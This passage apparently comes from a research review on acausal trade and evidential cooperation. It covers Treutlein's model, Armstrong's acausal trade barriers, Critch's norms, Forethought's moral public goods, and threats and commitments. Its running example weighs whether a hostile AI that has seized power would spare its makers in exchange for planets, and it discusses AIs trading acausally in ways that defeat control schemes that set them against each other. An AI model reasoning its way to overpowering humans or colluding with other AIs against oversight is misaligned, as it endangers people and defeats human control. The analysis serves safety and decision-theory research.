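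The puzzle is sharpest in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. The predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is even and pays the $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has the same reason to be an agent that would pay as it would before a coin toss. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, it is no longer clear that there is an "odd" case to care about.

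Dai's own theory doesn't settle the matter. In a 2023 comment on cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), he says that UDT 1.1, a later version of the theory, is not updateless about logical facts. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons that the player will simulate it, learn what it predicted, and then take both boxes whatever the prediction was, so it leaves the large box empty. The player gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Vladimir Nesov had argued in 2010 that such a predictor might as well be a rock, since it doesn't respond to the player's decision. Dai answers that it differs from a rock because it predicts by reasoning about how the player thinks. He says the seemingly obvious remedy is to be updateless about logic, but that how to do this without running into other problems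 is still an open question.

Martín Soto explains one of those problems in a 2023 draft report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. With an ordinary coin, a predictor can run the agent's algorithm with the observation "heads" and see what it does, without creating a contradiction. With a digit of pi, the simulated agent might calculate the digit itself and notice that the predictor has lied to it. The predictor would have to tamper with that calculation too, and nobody has a principled way to say which parts of an agent's thinking belong to the calculation. For alignment, those parts could include much of the AI's thinking, because the facts that make alignment hard may be the same facts the AI uses to understand itself.

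The AI might try to treat its calculation as one more observation that could be mistaken, and suppose that it is a deluded AI in a world where alignment was actually easy. But this only gives that world a small credence instead of ruling it out, and if the credence is one in a million, the trade still requires about a million planets. To bring that number back down to 1.02, the AI would have to ignore the calculation completely while trusting the rest of its mathematics enough to predict what the survivors will do.

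Treating the weights as values doesn't automatically avoid the difficulty. When Garrabrant set out his view that the weights on worlds measure how much one cares about them, he kept ordinary probabilities for mathematical facts, though he was open to changing his mind. An AI that followed him would care about every branch but would still raise its demand to a billion planets once it had proved that alignment was hard.

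## Checking that the distant agent's choice depends on the AI's

Whatever an AI's weights on possible worlds mean, it has no reason to cooperate with a distant agent whose choice doesn't depend on its own. The acceptance rule multiplies everything the AI might receive by the dependence d, which is how much more likely the distant agent is to cooperate if the AI does. Knowing that a partner exists doesn't show that d is above zero. The LessWrong wiki article on acausal trade suggests that a superintelligent AI could infer that others like it exist, because greater intelligence helps an agent with almost any goal. The AI would still have to work out why any of their choices would depend on its own.

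### How choices can depend on each other without contact

The distant agent may predict the AI's choice by building a model of the AI, and cooperate only if the model does. If the model matches the AI 90% of the time, whichever choice the AI makes, the distant agent cooperates with probability 0.9 if the AI cooperates and 0.1 if it doesn't. The difference, d, is 0.8. A good record of predictions is not enough to show that the distant agent's choice depends on the AI's. If 95% of AIs refuse to cooperate, an agent that always predicts refusal is right 95% of the time, but d is zero because its prediction is the same whatever the AI chooses.

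Two agents may also reason alike without either one modelling the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the distant agent runs the same decision procedure as the AI, and that otherwise it decides on unrelated grounds and cooperates 30% of the time. The distant agent then cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if the AI cooperates, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the AI doesn't. The dependence is the difference, 0.2, which equals the chance that they share a procedure.

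Alternatively, each agent may read the other's program. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither side could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest example cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is fragile, because a harmless extra comment in one program's code would end the cooperation. Oesterheld published a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. The 5% chance keeps two copies from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations stops after about 20 levels on average, and both copies cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so d is 0.95.

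Agents in an acausal trade can't send each other their code, so each has to work out what program the other is probably running. Mistakes in this prediction lower d.

CDT, EDT and UDT disagree about which of these connections gives the AI a reason to pay.

| Connection | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No, unless the AI can bind itself before the prediction or may itself be the partner's simulation | Yes, until the AI learns what the partner did | Yes, even after the AI learns what the partner did |
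| Similar reasoning | No | Yes, if the choice reveals something that the AI's own leanings did not | Yes for identical procedures, unclear for similar ones |
| Program-reading | Yes if the partner will read the program the AI submits, no if the partner only reconstructs it | Yes, on the same terms as prediction | Yes |

The point about leanings comes from the "tickle defence", which philosophers devised to explain why someone following EDT needn't avoid a harmless act just because it is a symptom of a disease. Suppose similar training has given two AIs a similar leaning towards cooperation. An AI that can observe its own leaning already knows what that leaning reveals about the other AI, so it learns nothing more about the other by cooperating. For d to be above zero, the two AIs must also turn leanings into decisions in similar ways.

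### Cooperating with many agents at once

ECL relies only on agents reasoning similarly. A large enough universe contains very many agents that think about cooperation much as the AI does but want different things. If the AI serves a mixture of their goals as well as its own, it gets evidence that they are doing the same. The AI doesn't need a partner that can repay it directly. For example, a gardener can help a telescope-maker, which helps an agent that wants fountains, which helps the gardener. Treutlein thinks humans might be able to cooperate in this way, whereas trades that require each side to simulate the other are probably possible only for superhuman AI systems.

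The agents must also face the same decision in some sense. The gardener on the dry planet would cooperate by building telescopes and its counterpart on the wet planet by planting gardens, so neither can infer that the other will do exactly what it does. They may still share a more abstract choice, such as whether to serve everyone's goals or only their own. If an agent doesn't see its options in those terms, the gardener's choice may be little evidence of what that agent will do.

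### Treutlein's model

In Treutlein's model, each of n players is a civilisation in a causally separate part of the universe, and all players know n. A player's type covers both what it values and what it can do. Each player knows its own type but not the others'. The players share a prior over all combinations of types, and each updates on its own type. A player of type t then assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other given player being of type t′.

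The model assumes that utilities add up across players, which excludes anyone who cares about average welfare in the universe. If all players of a type act alike, a player of type t has an expected utility of

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the utility that one player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. When n is large, the player's own contribution, u(t, t), hardly matters.

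Players also need beliefs about how the others' actions correlate with their own. The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs. In this model, every player then serves only its own goal. Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. A player calculates the expected utility of each action using the probabilities of the others' actions given that it takes that action. Any action with positive probability must have at least as high an expected utility as every alternative.

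If a player is certain to cooperate, the probabilities of the others' actions given that it defects are undefined. The definition avoids this problem by using a sequence of beliefs that give every action some probability and approach the equilibrium.

### An example with ten other agents

Suppose that any agent is equally likely to be a gardener or a telescope-maker. Each can keep to its own goal, producing 3 units for it and none for the other, or share, producing 2 units for each. These payoffs come from one of Treutlein's examples, in which agents of the same type always choose alike. If there are ten other agents, a gardener expects five of them to be gardeners and five to be telescope-makers. Let q₁ be the chance that telescope-makers share if gardeners share, and q₀ the chance that they share if gardeners don't. The gardener's options are then worth:

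- sharing: 2 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 × q₁ = 12 + 10q₁
- keeping to its own goal: 3 + 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 × q₀ = 18 + 10q₀

If the two types choose independently, q₁ and q₀ are equal, and the gardener does better by 6 units if it keeps to its own goal. If they always choose alike, sharing is worth 22 and keeping to its own goal 18. The gardener should share if q₁ − q₀, the dependence between the types, is more than 0.6. (Treutlein describes a game with ten players in all, but his sums are for ten others.)

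With m other agents, the dependence must be more than 0.5 + 1/m. No dependence is high enough if there are one or two other agents, but with a million the threshold is barely above 0.5.

To confirm that universal sharing is a dependency equilibrium, suppose there is a 0.9 probability that everyone shares and a 0.1 probability that nobody does, then change these to 0.99 and 0.01, and so on. At every step, sharing is worth 22 and not sharing is worth 18. But the outcome in which nobody shares is an equilibrium too. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The model can therefore show which beliefs would support a deal, but an AI needs some other reason to think that the dependence is above 0.6.

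### When cooperation is feasible

A deal is feasible only if each type expects to gain at least as much from the other types' concessions as it loses from its own. Treutlein weights these gains and losses by each type's beliefs about how common the types are. An agent that is certain all the others share its goal has no other type to trade with.

The example also extends to gardeners that only tend to choose alike. Let s be the dependence between agents with the same goal, and d the dependence between agents with different goals. The gardener should share if d is greater than s/2 + 1/m. When m is very large, d must be more than half of s. This threshold rises if the gardener thinks most of the others are gardeners. If it thinks 60% are, d must be more than three quarters of s. If it thinks two thirds are, d must be greater than s, so its choice would have to be stronger evidence about telescope-makers'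 choices than about other gardeners' choices.

Many agents will ignore this kind of reasoning. Treutlein models them as deciding independently and shows that this has the same effect as making their type rarer. In a very large universe, this doesn't weaken the case for trade if both types contain the same fraction of such agents. But if half of all gardeners and only a tenth of telescope-makers follow the reasoning, d is a fifth of s, and the gardener should keep to its own goal.

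Treutlein concedes that the shared starting probabilities are unrealistic. Without them, the gains from trade could shrink, or the analysis could break down completely.

### How the players divide the gains

Several outcomes may be feasible, and the players have to settle on one without communicating. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal.

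He chose the terms this way in the earlier example of two agents with ten and five units of resources, where each spent 1.85 units on the poorer agent's goal. The richer agent gained 1.3 and the poorer one 0.68, and the product of the gains was about 0.89. If each had spent 1.5 units, the gains would have been 2 and 0.30, with a product of 0.60. At 2.2 units each, they would have been 0.6 and 1.03, with a product of 0.62.

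Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten would multiply all of these products by ten and leave the choice unchanged, so the agents don't need a common unit of utility. Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance and then maximise their sum. Treutlein gives an example in which this leaves one player worse off than no deal would, so that player would not take part. He also thinks that distant agents are likely to discover the Nash solution early, because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms. The choice of rule affects d as well as fairness, because an agent's decision to follow one rule is weaker evidence about agents who have settled on another.

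When one type is rarer, Treutlein weights each type's gain by its starting probability. In one case, utility grows with the square root of spending and three quarters of the players are one type. The deal raises the common type's utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39, gains of 23% and 56%. The rare type gains proportionally more because the common type holds most of the resources, and even a small share of them is large compared with what the rare type's goal would otherwise receive.

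Some players may prefer a smaller deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, would each get 3 without cooperation. The Nash solution gives Alice and Bob 4.33 each and Carol 5.67, although Carol can do little for the other two. If Alice and Bob cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each. Treutlein proves that there is always some division that no group would want to leave, provided that outsiders make no threats. But that division may give someone less than they would get if nobody cooperated. An AI considering ECL therefore has to predict both whether others will cooperate and with whom.

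### From near-copies to aliens and other AIs

Even among humans, we don't know how much an agent's choice reveals about agents with other goals. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) gives an argument on each side. The case for cooperating is almost the same whatever someone values, which suggests that a person's choice is equally good evidence about people who share her values and people who don't. But her choice is stronger evidence about people who are more like her, and shared values may be an important part of that likeness. Overall, Finnveden guesses that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

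A figure of 10% would be too low for the gardener, who needs more than 50%, but it would be enough if the two types were equally common and each could give the other more than ten units for every unit it gave up.

Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave the values of a random alien species more than half the weight of his own. He says the same of AIs whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended, and he is unsure whether human choices are evidence about those AIs at all. Their minds and the decisions they face are probably less like ours than those of evolved aliens are.

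When the agent making the choice is an AI, the comparison may be reversed. An AI that wants paperclips may reason more like an AI that wants staples than like any human. It could then expect to gain more from ECL with the staple-maker than from human survivors, unless the survivors are good at predicting it or let a similar AI decide for them.

### Whether small influences add up

Even if an AI's choice reveals almost nothing about any particular distant agent, that can still be enough to justify cooperating when there are many such agents. Suppose d and s are both only 0.001. With a thousand other agents, the gardener in the example would need a d of more than 0.0015, so it should not share. With a million others, it would need only slightly more than 0.0005, so it should share. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being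 blue. Any one ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls.

This reply depends on the chances being largely independent. The uncertainty might instead be about a single fact, such as whether there is any dependence between distant minds at all. The gardener would then have a one in a thousand chance of influencing everyone, and would otherwise influence nobody. The expected number of agents influenced is a thousand in both cases, so an agent that maximises expected value would choose the same way in both, but an agent that is wary of relying on small probabilities might not.

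Treutlein raises a harder problem. To estimate d, the AI must work out what a similar agent would decide while that agent tries to work out the same thing about the AI. The correct estimate may depend on how the AI would respond to it, so the AI can't always settle on an estimate before choosing. In a comment on a draft, Max Daniel connected this problem to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. Treutlein answers that people need some beliefs about other agents even if they can't solve the problem, and that bargaining theory may improve their guesses.

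### Choice in a deterministic multiverse

Another objection is that choices make no difference in a deterministic multiverse. If Everett was right, the quantum state of everything evolves by a fixed law, so the total good across all branches was settled from the start.

The fact that a fixed law determines the total is no more a reason not to trade than it is a reason not to look before crossing the road. The AI's decision is one of the steps by which the law produces that total, just as a deterministic chess program produces its move by comparing it with others. The AI doesn't know the total in advance, and it can expect a better one if it turns out to be an AI that makes good choices.

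Even if some version of the AI makes each choice in some branch, one choice can be far more common than the other. An AI whose reasoning favours paying might pay in 99.9% of its branches and refuse in the rest because of quantum accidents, while one whose reasoning favours refusing would do the reverse. A distant agent that predicts the AI's reasoning can respond to that difference.

Determinism may be more of a problem for CDT. In an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Bob has written on a slip of paper that the past state of the world will cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, while Bet 2 wins $1 if he is right and loses $10 if he is wrong. Bet 1 pays $9 more in either case, and you can't affect the past, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend it. Yet everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, while everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some philosophers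 question whether this is a genuine decision problem. If it is, someone's choice can be relevant evidence about things she can't affect, which is what a follower of EDT needs for acausal trade.

### The timing problem

The distant agent also needs a reason to keep its side of the deal, so the AI's choice has to depend on the distant agent's. In the planet deal, the surviving humans may have excellent predictors by the time they act, but the hostile AI may be a much worse predictor when it first has the chance to kill its makers. Suppose it spares its makers only if it predicts that the survivors will do their part, and it is right 60% of the time. The probability that it spares them is then 0.6 if the survivors do their part and 0.4 if they don't, so d′, the dependence from the survivors' side, is only 0.2. Even if d is 1, a deal exists only if the survivors value the saved planet at more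 than five ordinary ones. If the AI were right 99% of the time, d′ would be 0.98, and they would need to value it at only slightly more than one.

The AI can postpone part of its sacrifice. Leaving humans their sunlight takes little from it until it can use all the sunlight itself, and by then it may predict well. But keeping humans alive while it is still gaining power could slow it down or give them a chance to stop it, and it has to accept those risks early. It could kill everyone and store scans of their brains, which would require less of it, but that is not what the survivors want in return.

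Waiting may still be worthwhile, because an AI that spares humans now can change its mind later. Suppose it thinks the deal has a 50% chance of proving sound, and that a sound deal would be worth 1.2 planets. It should then be willing to give up as much as 0.6 planets to keep the option open.

Finnveden points out that an AI that follows EDT can influence only things it hasn't yet learned about. Once it knows that the survivors have kept their side of the trade, sparing humans gets it nothing more. It therefore needs to learn how their choice depends on its own without learning what they chose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a similar tension for long-lasting agreements. The usual advice is to delay them until we know much more, but some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty and so have to be made early.

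An AI that follows EDT may therefore become a good enough predictor only after it has learned so much that it no longer has a reason to trade. An AI that follows UDT doesn't lose that reason when it learns what the survivors did, but it still has to bear the early costs. Either AI could commit at the start to terms it will work out later, but it might then be bound to a bad deal.

### How to estimate d

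An evaluator can estimate the dependence as follows:

1. Identify what connects the two choices, whether a prediction, a shared procedure or a reconstructed program. If nothing does, d is zero.
2. Estimate how likely the distant agent is to pay if the AI pays, then how likely it is to pay if the AI doesn't, and subtract.
3. If the AI follows EDT, allow for everything it will know when it has to act, including its own leanings.
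4. Leave out the chance that the distant agent's world exists, because the weight w_B already covers it.
5. Repeat the estimate from the distant agent's side to get d′. If there are many agents on each side, estimate s as well.

For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the survivors reward AIs that they predict will spare humans, and that otherwise they reward nobody. If their predictions are right 85% of the time whatever the AI does, they reward the AI with probability 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 if it spares humans and 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 if it doesn't, so the dependence is 0.28. If an EDT-following AI also has a 30% chance of learning what they did before it has to act, the average dependence falls to about 0.2. With ten planets on offer and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the AI needs a dependence of more than 0.4, so it should refuse.

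An estimate of d is probably too high if it gives only the chance that the distant agent keeps its side of the deal, since that chance can be 90% even when d is zero. The estimate is also suspect if the predictor's record comes from AIs that nearly all made the same choice, or if the two agents have similar goals or training but nobody has shown that they would reason alike about this deal. For an AI that follows EDT, the estimate is also suspect if it stays the same however much the AI learns about what the distant agent did.

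## Settling terms and refusing threats

Once an AI has found that its choice and a distant agent's depend on each other, it still has to decide whose goals the deal should serve. Treutlein's bargaining solution divides the gains among a given list of players, so the AI needs another way to choose those players.

Armstrong uses the rooms from his model to compare three answers. In his "waiting souls" version, a representative of each goal negotiates before the universe begins, without knowing which agents will exist. In the "existing souls" version, a goal counts only if an agent with that goal exists somewhere. In the third, agents may join only if the deal is better for them than no deal.

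Suppose two agents each have an independent 20% chance of existing. As in Armstrong's earlier example, an agent that has already raised its partner's utility by x gives up x of its own for each further unit. Waiting souls would weight the two goals equally, since both are equally likely to have an agent. Each agent that exists would then help until it was giving up as much utility as its partner gained, providing 1 unit and giving up 0.5 in total. Existing souls would count the partner's goal at only 20%, so each agent would provide 0.2 units and give up 0.02.

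| | Expected gain to each goal before anyone exists | Expected gain to an agent that knows it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting souls** | 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| **Existing souls** | 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.036 | 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.02 |

An agent that joins a deal only for its own advantage would refuse the waiting souls' deal and accept the other. Each refusal makes a deal worth less to the remaining agents, so more of them may drop out.

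### Deals made before anyone exists

If the waiting souls represent every possible agent, they end up with a single joint utility function, which every agent that comes to exist is supposed to maximise. The gardener would then spend part of its planet on goals that no actual agent has.

Armstrong argues that an existing agent has no reason to honour such a deal. In counterfactual mugging, an agent can gain by committing, before the coin lands, to pay. But no agent can commit before it exists, and once it exists it knows which goals it has. If someone tells the gardener that it had a 50% chance of being created to want telescopes, the gardener gains nothing by building some.

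A follower of UDT could object that it chooses by its starting weights, under which the waiting souls' deal is better (0.1 against 0.036). Armstrong answers that an agent that had turned down the deal would never profit from changing its mind. He adds that humans aren't ideal followers of such a theory and needn't build AIs that are. This explains why agents might not join, but it won't persuade someone who already thinks an agent should choose by its starting weights.

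Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone simulated the agents before they existed, the simulated agents could benefit from a deal, and so could an agent that was unsure whether it was one of them. A large network of agents might enforce the deal. And if worlds without the gardener are real and the gardener cares about them, Armstrong treats the deal as an ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and an unreachable part of this one.

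Armstrong also asks how the agents could share a common prior. If the gardener thinks possible garden-lovers outnumber possible telescope-lovers by two to one, and the telescope-maker thinks the reverse, they will maximise different mixtures while each believes it is keeping the agreement. They would also have to exclude logically impossible agents, and it is unclear how much effort they should spend identifying them. An agent that could exist only if 17 × 19 were 324 is easy to exclude. But if alignment is hard for mathematical reasons, the grateful survivors of a world where it is easy may be impossible too, and showing that could take an enormous amount of work.

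### Blocking a trade, and being too unusual for one

Designers may not want their AI to trade at all. Some of Armstrong's ideas for controlling AIs involve setting them against each other, which would fail if they cooperated. In *Acausal trade barriers*, he describes a change to an AI's goal that removes the incentive to trade. His example uses a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker, with the same payoffs as the gardener and the telescope-maker.

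Let g be the number of gardens and X the event that switches the gardener on, which is almost certain to happen. The designers replace g with

g′ = g − E(g | not X),

where the second term is the number of gardens they would expect if nobody switched the gardener on. If both systems cooperate, there are ten gardens. But the telescope-maker can't see whether the gardener is running and would have planted those ten anyway, so g′ is about zero. If both keep to their own goals, there is one garden, and without the gardener there would be none, so g′ is 1. The gardener now prefers to stay at home.

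One commenter complained that Armstrong had simply changed the payoffs from 10 and 1 to 0 and 1. Armstrong replied that the formula removes the AI's gains from trade without anyone having to know their size. Another commenter worried that the AI would replace other garden-makers with its own subagents, so that their gardens counted as its own work. The barrier also fails if the gardener may be in a simulation, because the people running the simulation can see X and reward the gardener accordingly. Armstrong suggested making an AI care less about a world the more it looks simulated, but the AI would then do worse if it really were in a simulation.

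Some agents may have little to gain from trade even without a barrier. Armstrong points out that distant agents know only rough statistics about who is likely to exist, and an unusual agent has no way to tell them about itself. He imagines a group of humans who share a goal and appoint one member to decide for everyone. By coincidence, they pick someone whose reasoning is unconnected to the others'. Distant agents will treat humanity as they would have anyway, so that person can refuse to cooperate and lose nothing. The group can't plan to exploit this, because distant agents could predict such a plan. If every agent is unusual enough, Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all.

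### Shared norms instead of separate deals

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* compares deals between people with different moral views to two children swapping packed lunches. Both people can think the deal makes things better by their own moral views. An AI could look for such deals with one distant agent at a time, but it would have to work out what each agent wanted.

Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that this is inefficient. A civilisation does better to ask what distant civilisations value in general and produce that, because many of them will then reward it simultaneously. The civilisation can also help decide which norms they all follow, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade.

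Critch also thinks that civilisations can reach agreement without simulating each other. If A simulates B, which is simulating A, the simulations never end. He prefers written proofs, and recommends a result called Payor's lemma. Write □x for "x is provable", and let x be the claim that both civilisations follow some norm. Suppose each resolves to follow the norm if it can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. Six lines are then enough to derive x:

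1. x → (□x → x), which holds for any claim.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone who can prove x can use line 1 to prove what follows from it.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is what the two resolutions amount to.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch expects norms about boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. Under these norms, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to discover such norms. But he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover or obey them, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

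Wei Dai, commenting on the post, sees no particular reason to expect norms. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, write them down as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Dai also thinks that humanity is quite likely to lose control of AI, and sees no reason to think humanity is unusual in this. If so, most of the traders may be unaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, which would make it even harder to guess what the traders value.

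Critch answered that merging is risky. The parties must agree on whether to add or multiply their utilities, and one might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. They would also need rules about when to merge and with whom, so he considers boundaries more basic than utility functions. This is a reasonable answer to Dai's first point, but it doesn't show what a population of mostly unaligned AIs would agree on.

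A later review of Critch's post called it a good contribution but questioned several of its claims. The reviewer argued that the norms might depend on facts about the universe that we don't know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason we haven't thought of. The reviewer was also unconvinced by the use of proofs, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas.

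According to the review, even an AI that followed the norms might not be kind to humans, because other civilisations might consider us too primitive to count as a party. Or they might take our treatment of animals as proof that we don't cooperate, and feel free to treat us the same way. A commenter on the EA Forum assumed that the cooperators would be everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them, and that anyone who tried to exploit the system would automatically be excluded.

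Critch has since proposed a way to think about which moral claims very different beings could agree on. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he imagines a game in which participants who can't communicate all try to give the same answer to a moral question. They can rely only on the question and what they know about the pressures that allow civilisations to survive and grow.

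### A million people and a good they all value

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) calculates how much agents could gain by serving shared values. A moral public good, such as the end of factory farming, is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves.

Forethought imagines a society of a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy. They can use their galaxies either to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create "consensium", Forethought's term for something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values both goods linearly, and values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium.

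If each person fills her own galaxy with simulations of herself, she gets a value of 1. If everyone chooses consensium instead, she gets a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to her, for a total value of 1,000. The deal is worthwhile for any group of more than a thousand people.

Ordinary swaps between two people with linear returns are far less valuable. If each owns a galaxy and they find a way to satisfy both of them almost perfectly in both galaxies, each gets at most twice as much as before. To gain a hundredfold, they would need a design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. (The gardener can gain tenfold from a single partner, but only because each planet is so much better suited to the other's goal.)

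But each of the million people would rather leave it to everyone else to make consensium. Someone who keeps her own galaxy for simulations while the others do so gets 999.999 + 1, or about 1,001. Voluntary contracts may not solve this. Forethought models a contract among 100 million people that takes effect if 90% of them sign. Each signatory then pays $1 and gets $900 worth of benefit. In equilibrium, the contract has a 0.001% chance of taking effect, because each person hopes that enough others will sign. Governments usually solve the problem with taxes, but distant civilisations have no common government.

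According to Forethought, ECL removes the incentive to leave making consensium to others. An agent that simulates itself gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are simulating themselves, but those simulations are worthless to it unless the agents are its exact copies. If it makes consensium instead, it gets evidence that they are making consensium too, all of which it values. Even a dictator who owned every galaxy within reach would have this reason to make consensium.

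The agent's gain depends on the ratio of correlated agents that share its taste for consensium to those that share its private goal. Forethought suggests the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰, but its basic formula treats all these agents as equally correlated with the agent. Suppose instead that the agent's dependence is 1 with its exact copies and 0.01 with everyone else. If it values simulations of itself a thousand times as much as consensium, there must be about 100,000 others for each copy before it favors consensium. The writers at Forethought disagree about how closely an agent's private values are tied to the way it makes decisions, and so about the size of the multiplier.

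The argument also depends on people's preferences. Someone who always gives a tenth of her income to good causes, however much good the money does, would give no more because of ECL. The shared good might also be worthless or harmful, since people could agree to leave most of space as a nature reserve or to punish wrongdoers excessively. The largest group is not always the best one to join, since a nationalist who values her country's good a hundred times as much as consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

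If Dai is right that most traders are unaligned AIs, they may have no shared good to promote. Forethought thinks that traders capable of ECL might have only practical aims in common, such as survival, growth and knowledge.

### Offers and threats

A distant agent that can work out what an AI wants can also work out what it would hate, so it could make threats as well as offers. An offer could make the AI better off than if the agent had left it alone, and refusing it leaves the AI no worse off. A threat makes the AI worse off if it refuses.

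A distant agent can't damage anything the AI owns, so it can only threaten to create things the AI doesn't want. Armstrong concludes that only goals with a "negative side" are open to extortion. An AI that only wants more gardens is fairly safe, but one that wants less suffering is not, because anyone anywhere could create more suffering. Forethought adds that people who coordinate around shared values may become easier to threaten as a group, because a single threat can involve something they all dislike.

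Suppose the gardener hates weeds, and a field of them is as bad for it as a garden is good. A distant system will grow ten fields of weeds unless the gardener gives up its one garden to build telescopes. If the gardener is certain the threat is real, it loses 1 by giving in and 10 by refusing. But growing weeds doesn't produce telescopes, so the other system has little reason to threaten an agent it expects to refuse.

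The gardener should therefore compare policies. Suppose it has a 50% chance of facing this threat if it is the kind of agent that gives in, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Giving in costs it an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 gardens, and refusing costs 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so refusing is better. If agents that refuse had more than a 5% chance of facing the threat, giving in would be better. The case for refusing therefore depends on those who make threats being good predictors and wanting something other than to do harm. A follower of UDT could keep refusing even when it knew the threat was real, whereas a follower of EDT would then give in.

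Matolcsi designed his proposal so that it wouldn't count as a threat. In the version with simulations, an AI that spares its makers gets ten planets, and an AI that doesn't spare them can still expect to have a computer to run on. He strongly agrees with Soares that nobody should threaten simulated AIs with eternal torture. His reasons are mostly moral, but he also thinks Soares may be right that a smart AI would refuse to give in.

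It is less clear whether Matolcsi's terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival are an offer or a threat, because that depends on what the AI compares them with. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humanity, give it a 50% chance if it left humans alone, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them. He wants every AI to benefit from having been created, and a 25% chance of surviving is a gain compared with never having existed, but it is a 75% chance of death compared with being left to run undisturbed.

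Stories about acausal threats have caused some people real distress. Critch blames this on a preoccupation with the worst possible trades and believes the subject contains no powerful dangerous ideas that hold up under careful thought. A commenter on his post mentioned an argument from *Project Lawful*, an online fiction, that agents would probably coordinate to stop anyone from deliberately making the world as bad as possible by another agent's standards.

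### Whether to commit in advance

An agent can try to get better terms by committing before the other side does. If the gardener and the telescope-maker each commit to taking at least 80% of the gains, they can't make a deal, although both would have accepted half. Forethought describes a similar race over public goods. People could avoid contributing to a public good by changing their own values so that they no longer cared about it. An organiser could deter them by committing first to a contract that includes everyone who ever cared about the good, but they might change their values before the organiser committed.

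Commenters on Matolcsi's post advised him not to commit to his proposal yet. One thought he should promise only to consider the argument carefully once humans had safely built superintelligent AI, because acausal trade could be "really scary" and he might regret a stronger commitment. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket promise while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail. But he feared that if he promised only to think about it, he would later have nothing personal at stake and would decide he was a total utilitarian after all.

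Another commenter doubted that Matolcsi could commit himself even if he wanted to, because nothing he can do today would bind his later self. Dai had compared such a commitment to a child's vow about comic books. Matolcsi replied that the child's vow would probably work if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the child's later wealth, and that he was asking no more of his future self. The response was that most people hardly notice such a small sum because each extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer, but that this wouldn't be true of a future utilitarian with linear returns. If he owned a billion planets, a hundred-millionth would be ten planets that he could otherwise fill with happy people.

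Matolcsi then suggested promising to go ahead if he finds no serious new drawbacks and the costs and benefits are still roughly what they seemed in 2024. This protects him against blackmail he hasn't foreseen. But his later self, whose judgement he doesn't trust, would decide whether the conditions were met.

One commenter thought that the deal could still work despite this uncertainty, because a young AI wouldn't know whether the survivors would keep their word either, and might put the chance at 50%. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and ten planets on offer, sparing humans would then give the AI an expected weighted gain of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 planet, against a weighted loss of 0.8. It should refuse if it thinks the chance is below 40%. If it puts the chance at 1%, the survivors would have to offer more than 400 planets, and if they are reluctant to give up ten, they are even less likely to give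 up 400.

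## Predicting whether a given AI would accept

A hostile AI that seems to have taken over the world may be in a simulation run by humans who kept control of AI in base reality, the physical world that isn't a simulation. According to *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can take part in this kind of trade, because if it is in the simulation, its choice causally affects whether the people outside reward it.

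### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's scheme

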